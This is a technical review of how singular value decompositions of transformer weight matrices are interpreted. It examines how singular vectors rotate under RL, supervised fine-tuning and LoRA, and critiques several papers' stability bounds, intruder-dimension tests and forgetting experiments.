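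Their tests use sentences in which the model must work out who receives something. For example, after a sentence that mentions Simon and Andrew, the correct continuation of "Simon decided to give a basketball to" is "Andrew". In a set of Pythia-160M heads that earlier work had linked to this task, one to four of the 64 singular pairs were typically enough to reach the full score difference. This number fell during training. In GPT-2, the average number over 128 prompts varied between heads but was usually small.

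These counts are weaker evidence than they look because terms can be negative. Each count is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the total, so a few large positive terms may reach it while many others cancel out. If the 64 terms were independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and happened to have a positive sum, three terms would be enough about half the time.

A second measure avoids this problem. It divides the squared mean of the terms' absolute values by the mean of their squares, which gives 1 if all 64 terms have the same size and 1/64 if only one is non-zero. It also fell as Pythia trained. Franco and colleagues then randomly rotated the whole bases U and V while keeping the singular values, and the fall disappeared. The sparsity therefore depends on the singular directions, not just on a few large singular values.

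The control does not test mixing within a cluster. It rotates all of U and V, which replaces each vector with a mixture of all the others and changes the matrix, whereas rotating only the vectors in a tied cluster leaves the matrix unchanged. Suppose one feature pair accounts for the whole score, and its singular pair belongs to a cluster of three. Mixing the cluster splits the single term into three positive terms with the same sum. If the three are equal, the sparsity measure rises from 1/64 to 3/64, which still looks very sparse. A result of "one to four singular vectors" could therefore mean one to four separate features, or one feature that the SVD has spread over a small cluster. Distinguishing these cases requires rotating only the vectors within the cluster, as a later section describes.

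The largest terms often belonged to the smallest singular values, which happens when the tokens have large components along the corresponding vectors. Franco and colleagues cite this as further evidence that a few large singular values don't explain the sparsity. In a spectrum that falls exponentially, the smallest values have the narrowest gaps and are closest to the zero singular values of the unused directions. The vectors that matter most for these heads may therefore be among the least stable.

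Pythia encodes position by rotating each token's queries and keys according to its position, so the query-key product changes with the distance between two tokens. In a toy model with this encoding, the singular vectors of the product at distance zero still aligned with the features, including a pair whose target depended on distance. The targets were again unequal (24, 21, 18 and 15), so this result does not rule out near-degenerate vectors rotating from one distance to the next.

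### Masks over singular directions

*Beyond Components* makes more specific claims about single directions in GPT-2 small. Its method gives each singular direction a mask between 0 and 1, then trains the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original while switching off as many directions as possible. On the recipient-finding task, keeping about 9% of the directions gave an exact-match rate of 0.77. On a year-comparison task, the method kept fewer than 5%, but the exact-match rate was only 0.33.

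The paper then interprets individual directions in the query-key product of head 9.6, which helps to copy names. The first responds to the first token of the text, and the 28th responds to names, usually more strongly at their first mention. The seventh clearly separates people's names from actions, with average scores of +3.52 for names and −4.44 for actions, but this doesn't show that the distinction belongs to that axis alone. If the seventh and eighth singular values were close, many directions in the plane of their vectors could separate names from actions, and the clearest separation might be along one that the SVD did not return. The paper's main analysis of the head doesn't give the singular value gaps around these directions.

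The masks depend on the basis in the same way. When two singular values are tied, the SVD chooses an arbitrary pair of directions in the plane, and a mask that keeps one and removes the other can only choose between those two. The masks did better than keeping the largest directions or a random selection, but both alternatives choose from the same basis, so the comparison doesn't show how well the masks would work after a rotation within a cluster. The paper acknowledges that fixing the singular vectors may limit what the masks can express, and that its link between singular directions and functions "lacks formal justification".

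The paper includes biases by adding a row to each matrix, and also a column for query-key products. This can rotate singular vectors whose singular values are close, so the seventh direction of the enlarged matrix may not be the seventh singular vector of the plain product that Franco and colleagues study.

Intervening on a direction can show that it affects the model's output, but does not always show that it is the only direction that would. *Beyond Components* replaced the components along several gender-related directions with the average for the opposite gender and amplified the result, in one set of runs by a factor of 20. The model then reversed its choice of "he" or "she", which shows that the chosen directions can control the pronoun. Other directions in the same subspace might also control it, and an intervention on the whole subspace would work equally well in any basis.

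### Readings of MLP and output matrices

Full matrices have more crowded spectra, so single-vector claims about them need more care. Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, split the MLP matrices of GPT-2 models into what they call detector-effector units. In each unit, one singular vector detects a pattern in the input and controls how strongly its partner writes to the output. They measure how much each unit contributes to a prediction, and report that this is orders of magnitude faster than training an auxiliary model to find features. The method is fast and faithful to the weights, but its units aren't necessarily unique. If two singular values are equal, another equally valid SVD would divide the same total contribution differently between the two units.

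In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) question whether to decompose the whole matrix. They cut each matrix in Gemma-2-2B into blocks of columns, called tiles, and take the SVD of each tile. They measure the average share of a layer's output, by squared length, that lies along each output direction, minus the share for a random direction. For the MLP output matrix in layer 12, this difference was 0.122 for tiles and 0.015 for the whole-matrix SVD.

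This comparison favours tiles because directions from different tiles can nearly coincide and count the same part of the output repeatedly. The whole-matrix directions are perpendicular, so their shares add up to at most 1. Two directions from each of 18 tiles makes 36, and the matching 36 whole-matrix directions can have an average share of at most 0.028. The tile directions average 0.122, so their shares add up to more than 4, which means they must overlap heavily. The result still shows that some single directions carry much more of the output than the average whole-matrix vector does.

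Manvi and Tajreen don't check the gaps between singular values, and their score can't detect mixing within a tile, because rotating two perpendicular directions within the plane they span changes each direction's share of the output but not the average share.

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) studies the output matrix, which produces the token scores. It reads the top tokens from the left singular vectors for three models and, unusually, prints enough singular values to estimate some gaps. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the first value is 135.43, and the next 19 fall from 22.88 to 14.31, an average gap of about 0.48. A change E with spectral norm 5 could turn the first vector by at most about 5 degrees. For a later vector with an average gap, the simple bound 2‖E‖/gap no longer limits the rotation once ‖E‖ exceeds 0.24.

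For Gemma-2-2B, Miyashita describes a stepwise pattern of clusters after a first singular value of 409.66. Three values run from 107 to 74, six from 61 to 44, and ten from 41 to 32. Splitting the values between these groups doesn't isolate subspaces that are more stable than the individual singular vectors within them. The drop of 13 between the first two groups is smaller than the average gap of 16.5 inside the first, and the drop of 3 between the next two is smaller than the average gap of 3.4 inside the second.

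One theme in Gemma also appears in singular vectors with very different singular values. The first and fifth vectors have overlapping lists of top tokens, both in an old English spelling that uses the long s. The first singular value is 409.66 and the fifth is at most 61, so near-degeneracy can't explain the repetition. The theme may span more than one dimension, or several output directions may rank the same unusual tokens highly.

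Miyashita also compares the original models with versions trained to follow instructions, matching singular vectors by rank. Gemma's token lists stayed the same for the top 30 vectors. In Qwen, several lists of punctuation and brackets, including the second vector's, were replaced by words from several languages. According to Miyashita, instruction training reassigned those directions. That may be right, but the second singular value is at the start of the closely spaced run, where vectors can more easily swap ranks or mix with their neighbours.

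The paper cites the Davis–Kahan theorem and says the leading vectors usually survive because reinforcement learning changes only 5 to 30% of a model's parameters. But the theorem depends on the norm of the change and the gap between singular values, not on how many entries change. The paper doesn't compute the norm or the gap for these model pairs. For Qwen, it would be useful to compare the subspaces spanned by the first 20 vectors before and after instruction training, provided there is a clear gap after the 20th singular value. A high overlap would mean that the new token lists come mostly from a change of axes within a stable subspace.

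## How singular subspaces move during training and fine-tuning

Two checkpoints from the same training run share a coordinate system. The optimizer adjusts each entry of a matrix in place, so a given row corresponds to the same neuron or residual-stream coordinate in both checkpoints. The perturbation E = W_later − W_earlier is the sum of the updates in between. The same is true of a pretrained model and its fine-tuned versions, but not of networks trained from different random seeds.

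### How small steps add up

Suppose each update has a spectral norm of 0.1% of the gap below a leading subspace. The bound 2‖E‖/gap then limits the tilt from one update to 0.11 degrees. If a thousand updates are identical, the norm of their sum equals the gap, and the bound no longer restricts the angle. If they are independent random matrices, the norm of their sum is about √1000 × 0.1%, or 3.2% of the gap, and the bound is 3.6 degrees.

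The largest principal angle obeys the triangle inequality, so the total tilt is at most the sum of the tilts from each step. Over a thousand steps, though, a bound of 0.11 degrees per step adds up to 110 degrees, which is uninformative because the angle can't exceed 90. Each step's bound also depends on the gap of the current matrix, which may narrow during the run. In the avoided crossing described earlier, each v_1 was close to the one just before it, yet v_1 turned by 84 degrees overall.

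### Why reinforcement learning might rotate subspaces less

Several recent studies compare supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, with reinforcement learning (RL), which has the model write its own answers and rewards the good ones. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Path Not Taken* that RL in which a program checks each answer hardly moves the leading singular subspaces of the weights.

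Their argument starts with the policy, meaning the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs. An RL update reweights the model's own outputs instead of pulling the model towards someone else's text, and many algorithms also clip the change in each token's probability. Zhu and colleagues conclude that one update changes the policy only by a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Call the limit K. For a small change Δ in the parameters,

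½ΔᵀFΔ ≈ KL ≤ K

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the policy is to a change in each direction. If this sensitivity is at least μ along the update, then Δ has length at most about √(2K/μ). The same calculation for one weight matrix uses that matrix's share δ_W of the KL divergence and its own minimum sensitivity μ_W. It limits ‖ΔW‖, and Wedin's theorem turns this into a limit on the tilt of the top-k subspaces:

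sin θ_k ≤ ‖ΔW‖/γ_k ≤ √(2δ_W/μ_W)/γ_k

Here γ_k = σ_k − σ_{k+1} is the gap before the update.

The first inequality is slightly wrong because it uses the original gap without the correction from Weyl's inequality. Doubling the right-hand side fixes this, and the error is negligible for a single tiny update.

A bigger problem is that the second part of Zhu and colleagues' theory weakens the bound from the first. They argue that RL updates favour directions of low curvature, to which the policy is insensitive. μ_W is small in those directions, so the same limit on the KL divergence permits a larger ‖ΔW‖ and therefore a larger tilt.

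The argument also covers only one update. If T updates of equal size point the same way and F stays about the same, the parameter change grows by a factor of T and the KL divergence by a factor of T². In a run without an explicit KL penalty, Zhu and colleagues found that the KL divergence rose steadily. Any update, including a supervised one, changes the policy only a little if the learning rate is small enough. So the bound alone doesn't imply that a complete RL run will rotate the subspaces less than a complete supervised run.

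### The measured angles

Zhu and colleagues computed the principal angles between the top-k singular subspaces before and after fine-tuning, for both the left and right singular vectors, and measured the relative change in the singular values. Their models included Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with RL for more than 3,000 steps. RL left the leading subspaces and the singular values nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning changed both substantially more.

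The Qwen3-14B comparison is the most useful because the two methods started from the same base model and reached similar math scores. RL reached its score with less rotation. But similar scores don't imply updates of similar size, and the paper's text doesn't give ‖ΔW‖ for either method. It also doesn't give k or the gap γ_k at the cut. The gap is especially important because the comparison across layers uses the largest principal angle. If σ_k and σ_{k+1} swap places, this angle can reach 90 degrees even though the other k − 1 directions haven't moved.

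Zhu and colleagues counted the weights whose stored values were the same before and after each stage, which gives indirect evidence about the size of the updates. These models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which a change registers only if it exceeds roughly 0.2 to 0.4% of the weight's size.

| Model | Unchanged by supervised fine-tuning | Unchanged by RL |
|---|---|---|
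| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.8% | 68.3% |
| 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen | 2.8% | 36–38% |

The RL updates were probably much smaller. When Zhu and colleagues raised the RL learning rate, most of the previously unchanged weights changed, as one would expect if small updates had left them unchanged before. To first order, an update a tenth as large tilts a subspace by a tenth of the angle, so size alone could explain the difference in rotation. One could test this by scaling the RL change E to match the norm of the supervised change, then measuring the angles again.

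Results for other training methods also fit an explanation based on size. Zhu and colleagues found similarly small rotations in Llama-3-8B models trained with DPO and SimPO, which both learn from human preferences. They normally train on fixed pairs of answers instead of fresh outputs from the model, so the argument about reweighting the model's own outputs doesn't directly apply to them.

To show that direction matters as well as size, Zhu and colleagues looked at which weights changed. They approximated each matrix by its leading singular vectors and called the largest entries of the approximation principal weights. RL changed fewer of these than chance would predict. But large weights need larger changes to register in bfloat16, which would produce some of this effect even if the underlying updates did not avoid the principal weights.

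Zhu and colleagues then rotated the internal coordinates of some attention heads in Qwen3-4B without changing the model's outputs. In the rotated layers, the entries that RL changed overlapped with those changed in an ordinary run only at chance level. They take this as causal evidence that the pretrained geometry steers the updates. A simpler explanation is that the same update has different large entries when written in different coordinates. The rotation also leaves the singular values and the gaps between them unchanged, so the experiment gives little information about how far the singular subspaces turn.

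A third experiment restricted training to half of the weights in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. After 320 steps, the average score on four math benchmarks was 53.8 when training only the principal weights, 55.4 when training only the other half, and 57.4 when training all of them. This is some evidence that RL works better when it trains the other half than when it trains the principal weights, but the two halves are sets of matrix entries, and changing a single entry can affect many singular vectors.

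### Subspaces that contain every singular vector

An angle between subspaces is informative only if the subspaces could have differed. The left singular vectors of a full-rank square matrix span its whole output space, and the right singular vectors span its whole input space. Comparing the full set from before and after fine-tuning therefore gives principal angles of zero, however much the individual vectors have turned. Keeping only k of the vectors can still force some angles to be zero. For example, two 3,000-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space must share at least 1,904 dimensions.

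*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) and *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) both studied supervised fine-tuning and RL, and both kept all the singular vectors. The matrices whose angles they plot are rectangular, so the angles are necessarily zero on only one side. For example, a 1,024×4,096 key matrix has 1,024 left singular vectors, which span the whole 1,024-dimensional output space, so their angles are zero. Its 1,024 right singular vectors span a 1,024-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional input space, and that subspace can move. For an MLP matrix that reads from the residual stream, the side that can move has 4,096 vectors in 14,336 dimensions.

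Both studies report angles that start at 25 to 30 degrees and rise smoothly to 90, with almost identical curves for supervised fine-tuning and RL. Two random subspaces would give nearly the same curves. For random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, with k and d large and k at most d/2, the squared cosines of the angles range from 0 to about 4(k/d)(1 − k/d). The smallest angle would then be about 30 degrees for the key matrix and 25 degrees for the MLP matrix.

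These curves seem more likely to come from an error in the comparison, such as pairing the wrong matrices, than from fine-tuning replacing the original subspaces with unrelated ones. The new key matrix maps every vector perpendicular to its right singular subspace to zero, so E has to cancel W on those vectors. If the new subspace is unrelated to the old one, W's action on those vectors accounts for about three-quarters of its squared Frobenius norm, so ‖E‖_F would have to be at least about 0.87‖W‖_F. A change that large seems unlikely, because the supervised runs used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and the singular values moved by no more than about 0.005. An error in the comparison would also explain why the two curves coincide, since the angles between random subspaces depend only on their dimensions.

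*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* also contains a table of much smaller angles for the top k right singular vectors at several values of k. It includes a protected form of supervised fine-tuning, which removes the components of each gradient that involve the leading singular directions.

| k | Supervised | Protected supervised | RL after supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00° | 0.00° | 0.27° |
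| 8 | 0.00° | 0.00° | 0.68° |
| 32 | 0.69° | 0.00° | 0.92° |
| 256 | 0.84° | 0.00° | 0.98° |
| 512 | 13.93° | 11.79° | 1.03° |

According to the caption, all these angles are relative to the base model, but the last column's original heading suggests that its angles are relative to the supervised model. Either way, RL rotated the top eight directions more than supervised fine-tuning did, the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues found. Both rotations are below one degree, so this is weak evidence against their result, but it shows that the ordering can depend on k. The jump at k = 512 could come from a small gap between the 512th and 513th singular values.

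The zeros for the protected method follow from its design. If E has no component involving the top k left or right singular vectors, then W + E still maps each of the top k v_i to σ_iu_i. These pairs remain singular pairs, and they remain the top k unless another singular value rises above σ_k.

### Rotation and forgetting

Both studies connect rotation with forgetting. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B on a card game in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, but in a second test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. According to *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Llama's accuracy on the changed rules peaked at 17.5% early in supervised fine-tuning and then fell to 9.0%. RL raised it to 15.4%. Qwen's accuracy fell from a peak of 19.7% to 17.1%, and RL raised it back to 19.7%.

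To find the cause, Jin and colleagues took the model at the end of supervised fine-tuning and restored either its singular values or its singular vectors from the checkpoint with the best accuracy on the changed rules. Restoring the singular values had almost no effect on accuracy, while restoring the vectors changed it much more, especially for Llama. They conclude that rotation of the singular vectors matters more than changes in the singular values.

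Restoring all the singular vectors, however, restores nearly the whole matrix. If the old matrix is UΣVᵀ and the new singular values are Σ′, restoring the old vectors gives UΣ′Vᵀ. The spectral norm distance between these two matrices is the largest change in any singular value, which was about 0.005 in the matrices examined. The experiment therefore shows that the weight changes during that period affected accuracy, and that little of the change was in the singular values.

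Almost any update would have this second property. To first order, only the diagonal entries of M = UᵀEV change the singular values. In a 4,096×4,096 matrix, only one entry in 4,096 is on the diagonal, so for a random update the diagonal carries about 0.02% of the squared Frobenius norm. Nearly all the rest rotates singular vectors, whether or not the update causes forgetting.

*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* offers a different reason for the stable singular values. Rotating the space between two consecutive linear maps, which replaces W_1 by RW_1 and W_2 by W_2R⁻¹, leaves their product unchanged. The paper argues that training tends to produce such rotations because a rotation of size η adds only about η² to the squared norm of the update, whereas a change of size η in the singular values adds about η. But the second figure is also about η² once the change is squared. The loss is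 also constant along these rotations, so its gradient has no component in their direction.

Restoring only some of the vectors could show which part of the spectrum matters. In Llama, restoring the top 768 or the bottom 1,024 vectors recovered some accuracy on the changed rules, while Qwen's accuracy hardly changed. Nearly equal singular values on either side of the cut can distort this test. Suppose that directions a and b had ranks k and k + 1 before fine-tuning and have since swapped. Replacing the top k new vectors with the old ones puts a at rank k, but a is already at rank k + 1, so the resulting matrix contains a twice and has lost b. Cutting at a wide gap between singular values would make such a swap much less likely.

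The protected method is a more direct test because it prevents rotation during training. At checkpoint 800, the protected model solved 27 of 234 test problems on the changed rules (11.5%), compared with 14 (6.0%) without protection, and it was also slightly more accurate on the original rules. At checkpoint 1,100, it did slightly worse on the changed rules, with 6.4% compared with 6.9%. Protection also removes part of every gradient, so smaller updates could explain some of the benefit. Protecting a random subspace of the same dimension would help separate the effect of smaller updates from the effect of preventing rotation. Jin and colleagues call the method preliminary and acknowledge that their experiments don't amount to a complete causal theory.

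### Penalizing changes to the leading directions

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), whose corresponding author is also the first author of both 2025 studies, develops this idea with a penalty instead of a hard constraint. It adds to the training loss

λ‖U_kᵀEV_k‖_F²

where U_k and V_k hold the top k singular vectors of the pretrained matrix and E is the change since pretraining. The main experiments use k = 768 and λ = 1. They train Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B on math problems and then test them on both math and other subjects.

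The penalty covers only the upper-left k×k block of M, which links the leading directions with one another. The blocks that link them with the remaining directions tilt the top 768 as a whole, and the penalty doesn't cover these. It does restrain mixing within the top 768, such as the tilt of the top 100 towards directions 101 to 768. Consistent with this, the mean principal angle between the first k left singular vectors, reported for k up to 512, was smaller with the penalty than under ordinary supervised fine-tuning in all three models. These angles aren't comparable with the largest angles that Zhu and colleagues report, because a mean gives little weight to a single exchanged direction.

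The table shows the average score on six benchmarks outside math. Dynamic Fine-Tuning is a rival method that rescales each token's gradient by the probability the model gives that token.

| Model | Before training | Supervised | With rotation penalty | Dynamic Fine-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.6 | 43.3 | 43.4 | 41.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.1 | 52.7 | 53.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.3 | 41.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 |

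In the two Qwen models, the penalty prevented between a quarter and a half of the loss. Llama's average rose under ordinary fine-tuning, so there was no overall forgetting to prevent. In all three models, the penalty also gave the best average math score of the fine-tuning methods tested, so it didn't protect other abilities simply by stopping the models from learning.

The results don't establish that less movement means less forgetting. Dynamic Fine-Tuning preserved more of the Qwen models' other abilities than the penalty did, yet in Qwen2.5-3B it often moved the hidden states (internal activations) furthest from those of the base model. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* attributes Dynamic Fine-Tuning's good retention to poor learning of the math task. But in Qwen2.5-3B, Dynamic Fine-Tuning's average math score was 25.9, slightly above ordinary fine-tuning's 25.7.

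The paper also gives evidence on whether training behaves like random noise. In the first attention layer of each model, the upper-left block containing 5% of the entries of UᵀGV, where G is the gradient for one training example, held about 20% of the squared gradient norm. Random noise unrelated to the weights would put only about 5% there. The root-mean-square coupling between leading directions was therefore about twice the root-mean-square over all pairs. These figures don't measure how strongly neighbouring singular vectors are coupled, or how far the couplings cancel over many examples.

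### Stable update directions in pretraining

*Spectral Edge Dynamics* follows training from the start, including the pretraining of a 51-million-parameter model on simple stories and of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. It applies the SVD to the updates instead of the weights. Each row of its matrix X is one of the last 10 to 30 updates, with an entry for every parameter in the model. A right singular vector of X is a direction in which the whole model has recently moved. For GPT-2, this vector has 124 million entries, whereas a right singular vector of one of the model's MLP input matrices has 768.

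The gap between consecutive singular values of X, measured as a ratio, was largest after the second value in the story model (about 1.79) and after the third in GPT-2 (about 1.12). In the story model, switching the optimizer from AdamW to Muon moved the largest gap to after the first value. The paper links changes in this gap to grokking, a sudden late improvement on unseen data. The changes preceded grokking in all 24 runs with weight decay and in one of 24 without it.

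*Spectral Edge Dynamics* uses the Davis–Kahan theorem to argue that the dominant update directions change slowly. For the j-th direction, it bounds sin θ_j by ‖ΔG‖_F/gap_j, where G = XXᵀ is the Gram matrix described earlier and ΔG is its change between windows. But G doesn't determine the directions in parameter space, which are the right singular vectors of X. Applying the same rotation to every update in a window turns these vectors but leaves G unchanged. A bound on how far they turn has to use the change in XᵀX instead.

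Even with that correction, the ratio in GPT-2 is so small that the bound is informative only for small changes in XᵀX. The eigenvalues of XᵀX are the squared singular values of X, so a ratio of 1.12 makes the gap after the third eigenvalue about 20% of that eigenvalue. The bound 2‖E‖/gap, where E is now the change in XᵀX, therefore limits the tilt of the top three directions only if ‖E‖ is below 10% of the third eigenvalue. The paper assumes slow change between windows that have no updates in common, so shared updates do not make E smaller.

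The singular vectors of a weight matrix can also rotate while the update direction stays fixed. Suppose a thousand identical updates to a matrix W each add a small multiple of u_1v_2ᵀ + u_2v_1ᵀ, which couples the first two singular pairs of W. The coupling grows with every step, and when it equals the original gap between the two singular values, both pairs have turned by about 32 degrees.

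## Telling new singular vectors from mixtures of old ones

A strong low-rank update can do more than rotate the existing singular vectors. It can add a leading singular vector that resembles none of them. Most updates of this kind come from low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the pretrained matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows. The fine-tuned matrix is

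W + (α/r)BA

where α is a scaling constant. *LoRA* starts B at zero and A at random values, so training begins from the pretrained model. The change E = (α/r)BA has rank at most r, whereas full fine-tuning trains every entry of W and can produce a change of full rank.

### The intruder test

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth et al., 2024) compares each leading left singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix with every left singular vector of the pretrained one. It calls a fine-tuned vector an intruder dimension if its largest absolute cosine similarity with the pretrained vectors is below a threshold. The main results cover the ten vectors with the largest singular values in each fine-tuned matrix.

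In LLaMA2-7B models trained on math or code, LoRA produced intruders at ranks up to 256, but a rank-2,048 version trained on math had none. LoRA also produced intruders at ranks up to 16 in RoBERTa-base, a smaller model trained on six classification tasks. Full fine-tuning almost never produced any in the top ten vectors at thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9.

Models with more intruders also forgot more. The number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the loss on pretraining data across RoBERTa runs with different learning rates, and 0.59 for LLaMA2-7B. To test for a causal link, Shuttleworth and colleagues multiplied the top intruder's term σ_iu_iv_iᵀ in each matrix by a factor λ. The table shows some results, with forgetting measured as the rise in pretraining loss since fine-tuning began.

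| Model and task | LoRA rank | λ | Change in accuracy | Change in forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.7 | 0.0% | −33.2% |
| RoBERTa, entailment | 1 | 0.3 | −8.3% | −14.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B, math | 256 | 0.3 | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B, math | 16 | 0.3 | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B, code | 256 | 0.5 | −1.3% | −10.2% |

Strong shrinking sometimes reduced accuracy a lot, but at λ = 0.7 no model lost more than 2.7%. In RoBERTa, shrinking a pretrained singular vector with a similar singular value instead increased forgetting.

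Intruders can't be the only cause of forgetting, because full fine-tuning produced almost no intruders yet usually forgot more than LoRA. Which method forgets more depends on the learning rate. In experiments on GPT-2, *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) found that full fine-tuning at a suitable learning rate could learn more and forget less than LoRA.

### How mixing can trigger the test

A vector can have a low cosine with every old singular vector and still lie entirely in the space they span. Let y = (u_1 + … + u_m)/√m be an equal mixture of m old vectors. Its cosine with each of them is 1/√m, which is 0.50 for four vectors and 0.45 for five, so mixing five is enough to bring every cosine below a threshold of 0.5.

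A small update can produce such a mixture. Suppose the five largest singular values of W all lie within 0.001 of 10, and let E = 0.1yzᵀ, where z is the equal mixture of v_1 to v_5. The new leading left singular vector is then almost exactly y, with a singular value of about 10.1. The update's spectral norm is only 1% of W's, and the subspace spanned by the five vectors hasn't moved, but y still counts as an intruder under the test. An equal mixture makes the largest cosine as small as possible for a given number of vectors. A random mixture needs about 20 vectors before its largest cosine typically falls below 0.5.

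To tell a new vector from a mixture of old ones, one can add up the squared cosines between y and a window of old vectors whose singular values are close to its own. A sum close to 1 means that y is almost entirely a mixture of those vectors. In the example, a window of five vectors gives a sum of almost 1. For a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, a window of 50 would give an average of only 50/4,096, or 1.2%.

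The window has to be narrow, because the squared cosines between any vector y and a complete basis of old singular vectors add up to 1. The old singular vectors of a full-rank square matrix span the whole space, so y can only be "new" in the sense that it combines old vectors whose singular values are far apart.

Suppose the window contains every old singular vector whose singular value is within δ of y's. By the exact formula behind Wedin's theorem, the part of y outside the window has length at most √2‖E‖/δ. If y's projection onto the window is so low that at least half of y's squared length lies outside, then ‖E‖ must be at least δ/2. An update much smaller than δ therefore could not have produced y, however close together the old singular values were.

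*VeFA* (Wang, Gu and Huang, 2025) also replaces the largest cosine with a projection, but onto the leading old vectors that together account for a chosen share of ‖W‖²_F. This detects directions that the pretrained matrix hardly used. It doesn't detect a new combination of the 1st and 500th singular vectors if both are among the leading vectors. The random baseline can also be high, for example one half if the leading vectors span half of the dimensions.

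In *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute forgetting to updates that fail to preserve the column span of the pretrained matrix. In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) object that this can't explain why LoRA and full fine-tuning differ. The objection is right for a square matrix of full rank, because its columns span the whole space and no update can leave it.

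### Evidence that the leading intruders are new

The best evidence against mixing is that the old vectors still have close matches after LoRA training. Shuttleworth and colleagues show this in example matrices by plotting the cosines between the leading old and new vectors. Each intruder pushes the matches below it down by one rank, but the old vectors keep their matches. Mixing within a cluster would leave at least one old vector without a match. If five new vectors span the same subspace as five old ones and one of the new vectors matches none of the old, the other four can match at most four of the five.

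The interventions also provide evidence against mixing. If an intruder were a mixture of old vectors with similar singular values, its term would mostly carry out old functions, and shrinking it should damage the model, as shrinking a pretrained vector did. Instead, shrinking the intruder reduced forgetting, which suggests that most of its term came from the update. This doesn't prove that a direction causes forgetting by being new, because removing part of an update also moves the model back towards its pretrained state. A useful control would remove an equally large part of the update that contains no intruder.

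The contrast with full fine-tuning is weaker evidence than it seems. It shows that the leading singular vectors can remain stable under a typical full fine-tuning update. But a LoRA update can be much stronger in a single direction, so it might mix vectors that full fine-tuning does not.

The contrast between LoRA and full fine-tuning can disappear outside the top ten singular vectors. When Shuttleworth and colleagues examined more of the spectrum in LLaMA2-7B models trained on code, both methods produced similar numbers of intruders. Singular values in the bulk are so close together that mixing is a likely explanation for the intruders there.

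In *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, Sawada and Goyal (2026) found that a measure of new directions taken over the whole spectrum does not track forgetting. They added a penalty to LoRA training that spreads the update more evenly over its directions. Singular directions without a strong pretrained match accounted for 96% of the singular-value total under standard LoRA and 97% with the penalty, yet the penalized models forgot far less. In one comparison on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the penalty lowered perplexity on a sample of encyclopedia text from 19.6 to 14.7. Full fine-tuning of the same matrices also put most of the total on unmatched directions.

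### The strength at which a new leading vector appears

Shuttleworth and colleagues point out that adding a random rank-1 matrix stronger than σ_1 should create an intruder, though a weaker one is often enough. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) gives a formula for the minimum strength needed when the matrix is large and the update is randomly oriented. Xie and Alanwar apply this formula to pretrained weights.

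To derive it for a square n×n matrix, let E = spqᵀ, where p and q are random unit vectors and s is the strength. Suppose that W + E has a singular value z above σ_1, with left vector u′ and right vector v′. Write a = pᵀu′ and b = qᵀv′. Along each old pair, the defining equations of the SVD give

σ_i(v_iᵀv′) + sb(u_iᵀp) = z(u_iᵀu′)

σ_i(u_iᵀu′) + sa(v_iᵀq) = z(v_iᵀv′)

Solving for the component of the new vector along the old one gives

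u_iᵀu′ = s[zb(u_iᵀp) + σ_ia(v_iᵀq)]/(z² − σ_i²)

Now multiply by u_iᵀp and add over i, which turns the left side into a. Because p and q are random, each (u_iᵀp)² is 1/n on average, and the products (u_iᵀp)(v_iᵀq) have random signs and nearly cancel. This leaves a = sbφ(z), where

φ(z) = (1/n) Σ_i z/(z² − σ_i²)

The same steps on the other side give b = saφ(z), so φ(z) must equal 1/s. The function φ is largest just above σ_1 and falls towards zero as z grows. A solution therefore exists only if s exceeds a critical strength

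s_c = 1/φ(z_0)

where z_0 is a point just above σ_1. For a rectangular matrix, let c be its smaller dimension divided by its larger one and average over the non-zero singular values. The critical strength is then 1/√D(z_0), with D(z) = φ(z)[cφ(z) + (1 − c)/z].

A simple example is a 4096×4096 Gaussian matrix scaled so that its singular values run from 0 to about 2. Its critical strength is 1, half of σ_1. Above that strength, the new leading singular value is s + 1/s, and the squared cosine between u′ and p is 1 − 1/s². The last column of the table gives the estimated share of u′ that lies in the span of the 50 leading old vectors.

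| Strength s | New leading value | Cosine of u′ with p | Squared length in the old top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.03 | 0.55 | 46% |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.75 | 16% |
| 2.0 | 2.50 | 0.87 | 6% |

At a strength of 1.2, the largest cosine between u′ and any single old vector is typically well below 0.5, so the test classifies u′ as an intruder, even though nearly half of it is a mixture of old leading vectors. New vectors and mixtures are therefore the ends of a continuous range, and the window projection shows where a given vector falls in that range.

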